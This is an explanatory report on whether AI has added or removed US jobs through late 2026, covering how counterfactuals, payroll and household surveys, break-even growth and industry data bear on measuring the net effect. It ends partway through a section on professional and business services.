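# Has AI so far cost or added jobs in the United States? What the aggregate labour data show

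## What a net job loss or gain means, and which data can show one

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, American employers have used artificial intelligence (AI) for work that office staff used to do, such as drafting text, writing software and answering customers. Over the same period, technology companies have spent heavily on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Using AI can remove jobs, while building it creates them, and both can raise or lower employment in trades that neither use nor build AI. The net employment effect is the balance of all these losses and gains. The question for the United States is whether that balance was negative or positive by December 2026.

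Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports two figures from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, and it estimates that data-centre construction has run 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022. The difference, a gain of 111,000 jobs, is not AI's net effect on employment. The layoff count covers only announced cuts for which the employer named AI. It leaves out vacancies that managers chose not to fill, and it still includes laid-off workers who found another job a month later. The construction figure depends on where Goldman's economists drew the trend line. Neither figure covers the engineers whom AI companies hired, or the restaurant jobs supported by those engineers' spending.

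### Actual jobs minus the jobs there would have been

The net employment effect is the difference between two totals:

*net employment effect = jobs today − jobs there would have been today without AI*

AI's net effect on jobs is the difference between actual employment and what economists call the counterfactual, the employment there would have been if nobody had built or adopted AI. Suppose a country had 100 million jobs in 2022 and has 103 million now. If it would have reached 104 million without AI, the net effect is a loss of one million jobs, even though employment rose. If it would have reached only 101 million, AI has added two million. A fall in employment therefore doesn't prove a net loss from AI, and even a large net loss may appear only as slower growth.

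Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is the number of jobs there would be without AI, so every estimate of AI's effect has to approximate it. Analysts can extend the earlier employment trend forward and measure the trend gap, the difference between that projection and actual employment. They can also use a comparison group. In a difference-in-differences study, they take the change in employment among workers whom AI affects strongly and subtract the change over the same period among workers whom it affects little.

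Both stand-ins are harder to interpret for the years since 2022, because many other things also affected jobs in that period. A research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists rival explanations for why some occupations have done worse than others: over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs, and reliance on immigrant workers. It also cites evidence that job postings in the occupations most open to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when interest rates were rising. If a trend line starts at the height of the pandemic hiring boom, almost any later year will appear to show a job loss.

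AI may also affect the comparison group. *AI and the US labour market*, a study for the European Central Bank by Moder and Pommer (2026), places electricians among the occupations at low risk of replacement by AI. But electricians wire data centres, so AI may add jobs for them. If AI removes two jobs in the high-risk group and adds one among electricians, the gap between the groups is three jobs, while the net loss is one. A study of this kind can therefore show that one group has fallen behind another without showing whether total employment has risen or fallen. Moder and Pommer call the evidence on aggregate employment inconclusive.

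### Gross flows, people and temporary work

American employers hire and lose so many workers each month that any count of losses alone will look alarming. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports official figures showing that employers hired 5.4 million people that month, while 5.2 million left or lost their jobs. The net change is the small difference between the two. The layoffs in Goldman's count average about 5,000 a month over the 42 months it covers, compared with 1.8 million layoffs and discharges from all causes in June 2026 alone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026).

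A job gain in one industry also may not be a net gain. When an electrician leaves a housing site for a data centre, data-centre construction gains a job, but the national total rises only if the housebuilder finds a replacement. How often that happens depends on how many people are available to work. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, read the November 2026 figures as those of an economy at or very near full employment, with few people left to hire. If Weinberg is right, a good part of the building boom has moved workers between jobs rather than increasing the number employed. There was still some slack in October, when 7.1 million people were unemployed and another 6.0 million outside the labour force wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

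Counting jobs is also different from counting people. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers' payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026 while the unemployment rate fell by 0.1 percentage points. The rate fell because the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 178,000. Anyone measuring AI's effect would therefore have called November a good month or a bad one depending on whether they used the unemployment rate or payrolls.

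A payroll count ignores how long a job lasts, so a two-year job on a building site counts the same as a job in an accounts department that would have existed for decades. The net effect therefore depends on the date it is measured, and it can turn from positive to negative when builders finish their work, even if what AI does in offices hasn't changed.

### How AI removes and adds jobs

Most of this research uses a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, which here means machines and software. When a new technology lets capital take over a task, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). The technology also lowers costs, so the economy produces more and needs more people for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). If the technology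 creates tasks that people do better than machines, demand for labour rises again (the reinstatement effect).

The accounting behind this is short:

*wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added*

Automation raises value added and lowers labour's share of it. If that share drops from 60% to 57%, the wage bill falls by about 2% when value added rises by 3%, but grows by nearly 3% when value added rises by 8%. A technology that raises productivity only slightly can therefore harm workers more than one that raises it a lot. Software that is only slightly cheaper than the clerk it replaces still displaces the clerk, but saves almost no money that could create demand elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies".

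However, the wage bill measures total pay, so higher demand for labour may raise wages instead of the number of jobs, especially where few people are looking for work. These effects also exclude the building of AI. Moder and Pommer, who start from the same framework, state in a footnote that their analysis does not explicitly capture jobs from investment in AI. Following five channels separately helps show the net effect on American employment.

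**Displacement** happens when AI does a task that an employee used to do, so the employer needs fewer people. The employer may lay people off, leave posts empty when people quit, or hire fewer graduates.

Augmentation means that AI makes workers more productive at tasks they keep. Whether this raises or lowers employment depends on how customers respond to a lower price. In an invented example, a firm has 100 translators who each finish 10 technical manuals a month and cost $10,000 a month. The firm therefore produces 1,000 manuals a month at $1,000 each and sells them at cost. An AI tool then raises each translator's output by a quarter, to 12.5 manuals a month. The cost per manual drops to $800, and the firm cuts its price to match.

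What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Economists call demand inelastic when that number is below one and elastic when it is above one.

| Price elasticity | Manuals sold per month | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,563 | 125 |

If the elasticity stays constant as the price falls, employment is multiplied by *A* to the power (*ε* − 1), where *A* is the factor by which output per worker rises (here 1.25) and *ε* is the elasticity. The tool and the productivity gain are the same in every row, but the firm loses 11 translators at an elasticity of 0.5 and gains 25 at an elasticity of 2.

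The net effect also depends on jobs outside the firm. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend about $894,000 a month on manuals instead of $1 million, and the $106,000 they save can pay for workers elsewhere. At an elasticity of 2, they spend $250,000 more, which has to come out of some other budget. The first translation firm to cut its price also takes customers from its competitors and grows, even if total demand for translation hardly changes. Surveys of companies that use AI can therefore find rising employment at those companies while their industry shrinks.

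The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, finds that 66% of firms using AI use it only to augment tasks. Such figures don't rule out job losses, although people often find them reassuring. In the translator example, AI only augments the work, yet some translators lose their jobs in half the rows of the table.

**New tasks.** AI creates work for people who set up AI systems, check their output and sell services that were too expensive to offer before. Brookings cites research finding that new occupations created by earlier technologies added to employment, particularly where the technology augmented work. These jobs are hard to find in the data while they are new, because researchers sort existing occupations by how much AI affects them, which leaves out any occupation that doesn't yet have a name or a code.

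**Investment demand.** Building data centres and making their computers and electrical equipment employ people whether or not the AI proves useful. According to Lichtenberg, AI hardware investment in the US national accounts is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Part of that money buys imported equipment and supports jobs abroad. Companies may also fund part of it by cutting payrolls. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, has argued that even where AI does not replace a worker, companies spend on AI the money that paid for the role. If companies had spent less on AI, the Federal Reserve might also have set lower interest rates, which would have supported jobs in other kinds of construction.

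**Spending out of incomes and share prices.** If the translation firm in the example had kept its price at $1,000 and its sales at 1,000 manuals, it would have employed 80 people and made a profit of $200,000 a month, some of which its owners would have spent. Nationally, shareholders made richer by the rise in AI stocks spend more on restaurant meals and kitchen renovations, while people who have lost work to AI cut back. No statistical agency records whether a waiter's job exists because share prices rose, so economists can only model this effect by assuming how many cents households spend out of each extra dollar of wealth.

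### What each source of data counts

The payroll survey is the usual starting point for a national total. Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which account for about 26% of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The survey counts jobs, so a person with two employers appears twice. It leaves out farm workers, people who work for private households, and the self-employed who have not incorporated. If someone in that last group, such as a freelance illustrator, loses every client to an image generator, the survey does not record a lost job.

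The survey also sorts jobs by the employer's industry, whatever the employee does there. When a hospital chain lays off its copywriters, the survey counts the loss under health care, which is growing for other reasons.

Its precision is good for a survey but poor for this purpose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a margin of error of about 122,000 jobs either way on each monthly change, at 90% confidence, so no single report could show AI removing 10,000 jobs a month. Errors matter less over longer periods because once a year the BLS replaces its March estimate with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records. Over ten years those corrections have averaged 0.2% of employment, or some 300,000 of nearly 160 million jobs, which is about as large as either of Goldman's figures. As of October 2026, the published series rested on the March 2025 count, and every later month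 was still an estimate from the sample. New firms, including AI start-ups, enter that sample only after a delay, and the BLS fills the gap with a statistical model based on past patterns of business openings and closures.

The household survey goes to about 60,000 eligible households a month and produces the unemployment rate. It counts each person once, includes the self-employed, and records age and occupation, which makes it the main public source for comparing occupations, such as programmers with plumbers. But it has a much larger error, so employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month before the BLS treats the change as statistically significant. Every January the BLS adopts new population estimates, normally without revising earlier years, which can make employment appear to jump. There are no household data for October 2025, when the federal government was shut down.

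The unemployment rate leaves out some people who could not find work. To count as unemployed, a person must be available for work and have looked for it within the past four weeks, or be on temporary layoff. A graduate who cannot find a first job, stops looking and goes back to university is therefore not counted as unemployed.

In *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, BLS statisticians adjust household employment by subtracting the groups that the payroll survey omits and adding people with more than one job. The adjusted series follows payrolls much more closely, though the two still diverge at times.

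The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) tracks movement into and out of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) breaks down openings, hires and separations by industry and by size of establishment. The hires rate, which is a month's hires divided by employment, is the most relevant figure if employers are using AI to avoid recruiting. In June 2026, 3.2 million people quit, so an employer could shrink quickly without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. JOLTS does not record why an employer hired nobody, and its published figures are not broken down by occupation.

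Private payroll records are more detailed than the household survey. ADP, which processes pay for other employers, has records of workers' specific occupations and ages. Researchers can use them to follow groups too small for a survey of 60,000 households to track well, such as software developers in their early twenties. But ADP's clients chose to buy its services, so they are not a random sample of employers. Researchers need to reweight the data before using it to estimate national changes.

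Layoff announcements, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects each month, are the only regular source in which employers name AI as a cause. They cover the cuts companies say they plan to make and the reasons companies choose to give. Brookings points out that executives under pressure to show results from AI have a motive to credit it for cuts caused by over-hiring. The count can therefore include cuts that AI didn't cause, and it misses every job lost through a hiring freeze.

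### How many employers use AI

AI adoption, the actual use of AI by firms and workers, limits how much displacement or augmentation can have happened so far. AI exposure is a different measure, which scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure and low on current use.

The standard measure of AI adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of US establishments used AI in the latest survey, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. The share using AI is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The national figure ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). At the end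 of that period, about 14% of retail businesses used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance.

The Census Bureau's figures on business AI use from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the survey question changed. Until then it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows measured adoption rising from about 10% to 17% when the new question came in, as firms began to report uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old wording had missed. The two versions did not overlap, so an exact correction cannot be calculated. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* records that the government shutdown stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, just before the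 change. A chart of the joined series against employment would show a surge in AI use in late 2025 that was caused by the new wording.

A quarter of establishments can also employ more or less than a quarter of workers. Allen (2026) compares three surveys from late 2025 in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. Much of the spread comes from firm size, because firms with 250 or more employees adopt AI most and make up 0.9% of all firms but 56% of employment.

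Firm size can't explain the whole gap, since Bonney and colleagues get only 32% when they weight the Census answers by employment. The remaining difference from 78% is probably due to how the questions are worded and who answers them. The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives, who may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, but may also feel some pressure to report it.

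All these figures count any use of AI, and most use was still light. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Of the 41% of workers who used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, fewer than a third used it daily.

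## Reading the national totals: payrolls and the unemployment rate

American payroll growth nearly stopped in 2025 and recovered only partly in 2026. The unemployment rate was 3.6% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, reached 4.6% in November 2025 and fell to 4.0% by November 2026. One would expect weak hiring if AI were replacing workers, but unemployment fell during a year in which the share of firms using AI rose from about 17% to 25%. Lower immigration explains much of the contrast between weak hiring and falling unemployment, and it also makes a modest effect of AI hard to detect in the national totals.

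### Payrolls and unemployment since late 2022

Employers added an average of 166,000 jobs a month in 2023 and 2024 but only about 17,000 a month from the middle of 2025 into 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market*. The weakness began earlier than those averages suggest. *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession*, from the economics newsletter stayathomemacro, dates it to the summer of 2024, when unemployment had already risen fast enough to trigger the Sahm rule, a widely used recession signal. Well under 10% of firms were using AI then, so AI probably didn't cause the first part of the slowdown.

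The BLS first put 2025 job growth at 584,000, but cut the figure to 181,000 in February 2026, when it brought the payroll series into line with tax records. A month later it revised December's gain of 48,000 to a loss of 17,000 (Trading Economics, *US Economy Adds 64K Jobs in November*). That revision lowers the year's total to about 116,000, which matches the average of 9,700 a month in ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

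Hiring picked up in 2026, but unevenly. Monthly changes in jobs ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, with further losses in July and November (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The BLS initially reported a gain of 165,000 for October, and ABC News put the average for the year up to then at 86,000 a month.

The November report made the recovery look weaker. Economists had expected payrolls to grow by about 90,000, but they fell by 6,000. The BLS also cut September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, a combined reduction of 78,000. With those revisions, payroll growth averaged about 70,000 a month from January to November 2026.

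Monthly revisions of this size are normal. The BLS revises each figure twice, as employers send in late returns and as it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. It first estimated the August 2026 gain at 162,000, as reported in PBS News' *Hiring burst of 162,000 jobs in August puts the focus squarely back* (2026), then lowered it to 133,000 and later raised it to 186,000. It revised the September figure from 29,000 to 60,000 and then to 3,000. A reader who followed the headlines would have changed their mind about the autumn labour market several times.

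### Why unemployment fell while hiring was slow

As in November alone, the unemployment rate fell over the year to November 2026 largely because fewer people were looking for work. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million, to about 170.5 million. Applying each month's unemployment rate to its labour force gives roughly 7.9 million unemployed people in November 2025 and 6.8 million a year later. The number of people in work hardly changed, at a little over 163.5 million in both months.

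Part of this may come from the new population estimates the BLS adopted in January 2026, since a lower estimate of immigration would reduce the measured labour force even if no one left it. Payrolls grew by about 760,000 over the same twelve months, so the two surveys give different figures for how much employment rose.

Immigration did fall steeply, however. In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou used immigration court records to estimate that 548,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country than entered it in 2025. They also cite research in which measured payrolls rose or fell by one job for each of these workers who arrived or left. On that evidence, some of the jobs missing from the 2025 figures disappeared because the people who would have held them had left the country.

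Participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, also fell, from 62.5% in November 2025 (Industrial Supply Magazine, *Manufacturing, wholesale trade employment remain flat in November*, 2025) to 61.9% in October 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes little net change since January, so most of the drop came around the time of the new population estimates. The rate also falls as the population ages and more people retire. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom retire, the employment rate was 80.7% in March 2026, the same as its 2024 average, according to Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*.

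Economists combine these influences in break-even job growth, the monthly payroll gain that keeps the unemployment rate steady. The Chicago Fed starts from a trend level of payrolls:

*trend payrolls = working-age population × trend participation rate × (1 − trend unemployment rate) × payroll-to-household adjustment*

The last term converts employed people, as the household survey counts them, into payroll jobs. Break-even growth is the monthly change in the result.

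The October 2026 figures show how much the number of new jobs needed to hold the unemployment rate steady depends on participation. The household survey put the population aged 16 and over at 275.7 million, 128,000 more than in September. With participation at 61.9%, unemployment at 4.1% and about 0.97 payroll jobs for each employed person, that increase requires about 74,000 more jobs. If participation fell by 0.01 percentage points in the month, the number needed would drop by about 26,000, and a fall of 0.03 points would reduce it to roughly zero, but nobody can measure the participation trend that precisely.

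The population figure is also uncertain, because no agency counts everyone who leaves the country. In early 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected net immigration of 175,000 people a month for that year, and it later cut the estimate to 34,000. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) therefore gives a range for breakeven job growth in 2026, from 15,000 jobs a month if immigration is very low to 87,000 if it is higher.

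Other estimates are lower or fall within that range. *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (Murray and Vidangos, 2026), a note by two Federal Reserve Board economists, puts the break-even near zero, which makes a monthly job loss almost as likely as a gain even in a healthy economy. Oxford Economics' *What low breakeven employment growth means for the US labour market* (2026) puts it at 50,000 for August 2026 and forecasts zero for 2027.

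| Estimate | Period | Break-even, jobs per month |
|---|---|---|
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | 2023 peak | 250,000 |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | August–December 2025 | −3,000 |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues, with constant participation | End of 2025 | 30,000 |
| Murray and Vidangos | 2026 | Near zero |
| St. Louis Fed | 2026 | 15,000 to 87,000 |
| Oxford Economics | August 2026 | 50,000 |

Payrolls grew by about 63,000 a month between November 2025 and November 2026. If the break-even had been 50,000, the surplus of 13,000 a month would have lowered the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. If it had been zero, the same payroll growth would have lowered the rate by more than 0.4 points. The rate fell by 0.6 points, which fits the estimates near zero better, but this is only a rough check because a single month's unemployment rate is an unreliable starting point.

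Estimates of AI's effect based on a trend gap depend heavily on the choice of break-even. At the 2023–24 pace of 166,000 jobs a month, employers would have added 3.8 million jobs over the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026. They added about 0.9 million, leaving a gap of 2.9 million that would be easy to blame on AI. The gap shrinks to about 260,000 if the trend is 50,000 a month, and becomes a surplus of 0.9 million if the trend is zero.

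A low break-even could also hide an effect of AI. Cheremukhin and colleagues use a smoothed version of the actual participation rate in their main estimate, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell in real time how much of its decline reflects economic conditions. If older bookkeepers lose clients to AI software and retire early, participation falls, which lowers the break-even and makes weak payroll growth look normal. Participation accounts for the difference between their estimates of 30,000 and minus 3,000 jobs a month. Ageing probably explains most of that difference, but the model cannot separate ageing from discouraged workers leaving the labour force.

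Slow wage growth is a reason to doubt that a shortage of workers fully explains the payroll and unemployment figures. If employers were competing for a shrinking labour force, pay should be rising faster. Instead, hourly wages rose by just 3% in the year to November 2026, the smallest gain in almost six years, according to AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026), while prices rose by 3.7%. That points to weak demand for labour alongside weak supply. In 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had already described the job market as in a "curious kind of balance", according to Treasury & Risk's *US jobs market is rebalancing not weakening says Dallas Fed* (2025). AI is one of several possible reasons for the weak demand.

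### Tariffs, federal cuts, interest rates and health care

The industry figures show how unevenly job growth was spread. The BLS (2026) publishes changes over twelve months with a 90% margin of error for each industry. These are the figures to September 2026, as the BLS first reported them:

| Industry | Change over 12 months | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Private education and health services | +516,000 | ±106,300 |
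| Professional and business services | +123,000 | ±97,800 |
| Construction | +109,000 | ±77,700 |
| Leisure and hospitality | +62,000 | ±115,600 |
| Manufacturing | +40,000 | ±63,500 |
| Financial activities | −107,000 | ±46,000 |
| Information | −120,000 | ±39,900 |
| Government | −216,000 | ±105,100 |
| All other industries | +89,000 | – |
| Total | +496,000 | ±280,800 |

Private education and health services added more jobs than the whole economy did, so all other industries, including government, lost a combined 20,000. Government accounts for that loss, because private employers outside education and health added 196,000 jobs.

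Most of the government loss came in October 2025, when government payrolls fell by 153,000 while private employers added 13,000 jobs. Many federal employees had accepted an offer to resign with deferred pay. The Trump administration had chosen to shrink the federal workforce, so these losses are not evidence about AI.

Health care hiring has mostly followed the needs of an ageing population, but events within the industry can also move the national total. In February 2026 a strike helped cut health care employment by 28,000, which deepened that month's national loss. By November the industry's monthly gain had slowed to 17,000, from an average of about 31,000 over the year to September. If health care hiring keeps slowing, total job growth will weaken even if nothing changes in offices that use AI.

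The effects of tariffs and interest rates are harder to isolate because they reach many industries at once. ABC News attributes the stalled hiring of 2025 to high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy. Manufacturing partly fits this account, since its employment reached a low in December 2025 and had risen by 101,000 by October 2026. But the recovery coincided with heavy investment in AI equipment, which Rainey credits for some of the growth, so factory employment reflects both the effect of tariffs and a gain from AI.

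Interest rates also make the national totals harder to interpret, because the Federal Reserve sets them partly in response to the job market. It cut its main rate in September 2025, when hiring was weak. A year later it raised the rate because inflation was too high, and in early December 2026 investors expected another increase. If AI had lowered the demand for workers, the Fed would have had reason to keep rates lower than otherwise, and cheaper borrowing would have created jobs elsewhere. The national totals include those jobs, so they could show little change even if AI had directly removed many others.

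The November 2026 loss had little obvious connection with AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000 and construction 8,000. Over the year, the declines in information and finance deserve attention because both industries use AI heavily and both losses are well outside the margin of error. Professional and business services, which also has many office jobs that AI could affect, grew.

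### Few hires and few layoffs

Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, describes the labour market as "low hire, low fire". BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) puts the hires rate at 3.4% in October 2026 and the rate of layoffs and discharges at 1.0%. The hires rate was about 3.9% in 2019, before the pandemic, a difference of about 800,000 hires a month at today's level of employment. Layoffs are close to their historic low, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

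People with jobs have therefore been fairly unlikely to lose them, while people without a job have struggled to find one. AI could produce this pattern if employers used it to avoid recruiting while keeping their existing staff, but so could several other factors. Employers who struggled to find workers in 2021 and 2022 may be reluctant to let them go, and high interest rates discourage expansion. The low quits rate, which was 2.1% in October 2026, also reduces hiring because firms have fewer vacancies to fill when staff stay.

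Changes over the past year are evidence against growing displacement. In October 2025 the hires rate was 3.2% and the layoffs rate 1.2%, according to NACS's *U.S. Job Openings Increased Marginally in October* (2025), citing Reuters. Since then, hiring has risen slightly and monthly layoffs have fallen by 324,000. Monthly quits have risen by 320,000, which suggests that workers are a little more confident of finding another job. The job openings rate rose from 4.0% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024, and openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 that month.

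Job openings figures should be read with some caution. The BLS first counted 7.7 million openings for October 2025, the same number as for October 2026, but it now reports an increase of 569,000 between the two months, so it must have lowered the 2025 figure by more than half a million. Employers can also advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

Even a perfectly measured hires rate would not show a modest effect. Suppose AI leads employers to fill 15,000 fewer jobs a month than they otherwise would. That is 0.3% of the 5.4 million hires in October, and would lower the hires rate by about 0.01 percentage points. The BLS publishes the rate to one decimal place, and each 0.1 points equals about 160,000 hires, so AI could prevent several times as many hires without changing the published figure.

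### Could the payroll total show an effect of AI?

Goldman Sachs's estimates of AI's drag on job growth range from 10,000 to 20,000 jobs a month, far less than the payroll survey's monthly margin of error of about 122,000. Even the 96,000-job gap between the gain of 90,000 that economists expected in November and the reported loss of 6,000 is within that margin.

The survey's margin of error implies a standard error of about 74,000 jobs. Even if an economist knew exactly how many jobs employers would have added in a given month without AI, a true drag of 15,000 jobs would show up as a statistically significant shortfall in only about 7 months out of 100. With no drag at all, chance alone would produce such a shortfall in 5 months out of 100.

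Adding months together helps, because the drag accumulates faster than the error. The BLS margins for longer periods make the comparison possible:

| Period | Margin of error | Total drag at 10,000 a month | Total drag at 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | ±122,300 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 months | ±168,900 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 6 months | ±215,200 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 12 months | ±280,800 | 120,000 | 240,000 |

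Even added up over a full year, the larger estimate of AI's drag on job growth is smaller than the margin of error. The annual revision can be larger still. In February 2026 it cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The difference of 403,000 jobs, or about 34,000 a month, is well above the whole range of estimates for the drag. Any estimate of AI's effect based on the earlier 2025 totals would have needed to be redone.

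The BLS's next revision would, on preliminary figures, lower total employment in March 2026 by 79,000 and private employment by 178,000. For the economy as a whole, this is a minor correction of 0.1%. But a drag from AI of 15,000 jobs a month would add up to 180,000 in a year, about the same as the correction to private employment.

By 2028, analysts will know from tax records quite precisely how many jobs there were in March 2026, but how many there would have been without AI will remain uncertain. The St. Louis Fed's range for break-even job growth is 72,000 jobs a month wide, at least three and a half times the drag from AI, and it reflects uncertainty about immigration alone.

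The totals are more useful for testing claims of mass displacement. Suppose AI had left 1.7 million people, 1% of the labour force, out of work and looking for a job in November 2026. Without AI, the unemployment rate would have been 3.0%, the lowest since 1953, instead of 4.0%. It is hard to believe that the economy would have reached that rate while interest rates were rising, a trade dispute was under way and the federal government was cutting staff. A loss of several million jobs would imply an even less plausible job market without AI.

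The unemployment rate does not count displaced workers who have stopped looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 448,000 discouraged workers in October 2026. These are people who want a job and have looked within the past year, but have given up because they believe there is none for them. Other displaced workers could have retired early or returned to college. But the employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 was steady at least up to March 2026, which makes it unlikely that millions have left the workforce. Total hours worked in private-sector jobs also rose by 1.3% in the year to October 2026, so private employers were not using less labour.

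None of these figures would register displaced workers who found other jobs, perhaps worse ones.

AI could have modestly raised or lowered employment without a clear effect on the unemployment rate. A net loss of 200,000 jobs would raise the rate by about 0.1 percentage points if everyone who lost a job were looking for work, and a net gain of 200,000 would lower it by the same amount if unemployed people filled the new jobs. Either change is about the smallest that the published rate can show, and ordinary monthly noise would hide it.

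The totals are also weaker evidence against a large job gain than against a large job loss. If AI investment and its side effects had put 1.7 million unemployed people into work, the unemployment rate without AI would have been about 5.0%, which is plausible for an economy with tariffs and high borrowing costs.

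## Looking inside professional and business services and other office industries

Professional and business services, the largest group of office employers in the payroll survey, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, while information and finance together lost 218,000. The three sectors have about 34.4 million jobs, more than a fifth of the national total. Their combined employment fell for two and a half years after April 2023 and has been roughly flat since October 2025. Most estimates put it well below its pre-pandemic trend, but the estimates differ by millions of jobs, and AI is only one of several possible causes.

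### Consultants, cleaners and temps in one sector

The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides professional and business services into three parts. The first, professional, scientific and technical services (10.9 million jobs), covers law, accounting, engineering, computer systems design, consulting and advertising. The second is company head offices (2.6 million). The third, administrative, support and waste services (9.1 million), includes temp agencies and call centres, but also cleaners, landscapers, security guards and refuse collectors.

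Building services, security and waste firms have 3.9 million jobs, or 17% of the sector, and a chatbot can do little of that work. Temp agencies have another 2.5 million. A temp who packs boxes in a warehouse counts towards professional and business services, because the agency is the employer. The detailed figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics release for October 2026 show how differently these industries have fared:

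| Industry | Jobs, October 2026 | Change over 12 months | Change, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head offices | 2,630,800 | +5,600 | +0.2 |
| Temporary help | 2,526,000 | +74,200 | +3.0 |
| Computer systems design | 2,354,100 | −25,600 | −1.1 |
| Services to buildings | 2,312,900 | +25,800 | +1.1 |
| Management and technical consulting | 1,905,700 | +45,700 | +2.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 1,787,000 | +50,200 | +2.9 |
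| Legal services | 1,251,200 | +22,800 | +1.9 |
| Accounting and payroll services | 1,125,900 | −500 | 0.0 |
| Investigation and security | 1,048,800 | −1,000 | −0.1 |
| Business support, including call centres | 622,100 | −21,300 | −3.3 |
| Advertising and public relations | 478,200 | −2,900 | −0.6 |
| All other | 4,561,300 | +96,000 | +2.1 |
| Whole sector | 22,604,000 | +269,000 | +1.2 |

Temp agencies supplied more than a quarter of the growth. Computer systems design and business support, where programmers and call-centre staff work, shrank.

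Seven industries in the sector work almost entirely with text, code, figures, images or phone calls: law, accounting, specialised design, computer systems design, consulting, advertising and business support. Their combined employment grew by about 22,000, or 0.3%, while the rest of the sector grew by 1.7%. If the seven had kept pace, they would have about 110,000 more jobs, or 90,000 more if the comparison leaves out temp agencies. The test is crude because the list rests on judgement rather than a measured exposure score. The seven also differ a good deal. Law firms and consultancies do much of the reading and drafting that AI is good at, and both hired at a healthy rate.

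### Employment, openings and hires since 2022

Employment in professional and business services peaked at 22.85 million jobs in May 2023, according to monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By October 2025 the sector had lost 515,000 jobs, or 2.3%, and it has since regained about half of them.

| Sector | November 2022 | Peak since 2016 | October 2026 | 12 months to October 2026 | 12 months to November 2026, unadjusted |
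|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 22,792,000 | 22,850,000 (May 2023) | 22,604,000 | +269,000 | +210,000 |
| Information | 3,115,000 | 3,115,000 (November 2022) | 2,734,000 | −119,000 | −105,000 |
| Financial activities | 9,136,000 | 9,211,000 (May 2025) | 9,085,000 | −99,000 | −102,000 |

The last column uses Bureau of Labor Statistics levels that are not seasonally adjusted, but comparing one November with another removes most of the seasonal pattern.

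The October 2026 report attracted attention because professional and business services gained 70,000 jobs, more than the margin of error of about 47,000 for the sector's monthly change. Part of that gain may not last. A month later the BLS lowered its unadjusted count for October by 15,000, and hiring in November was flat in every major industry, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026).

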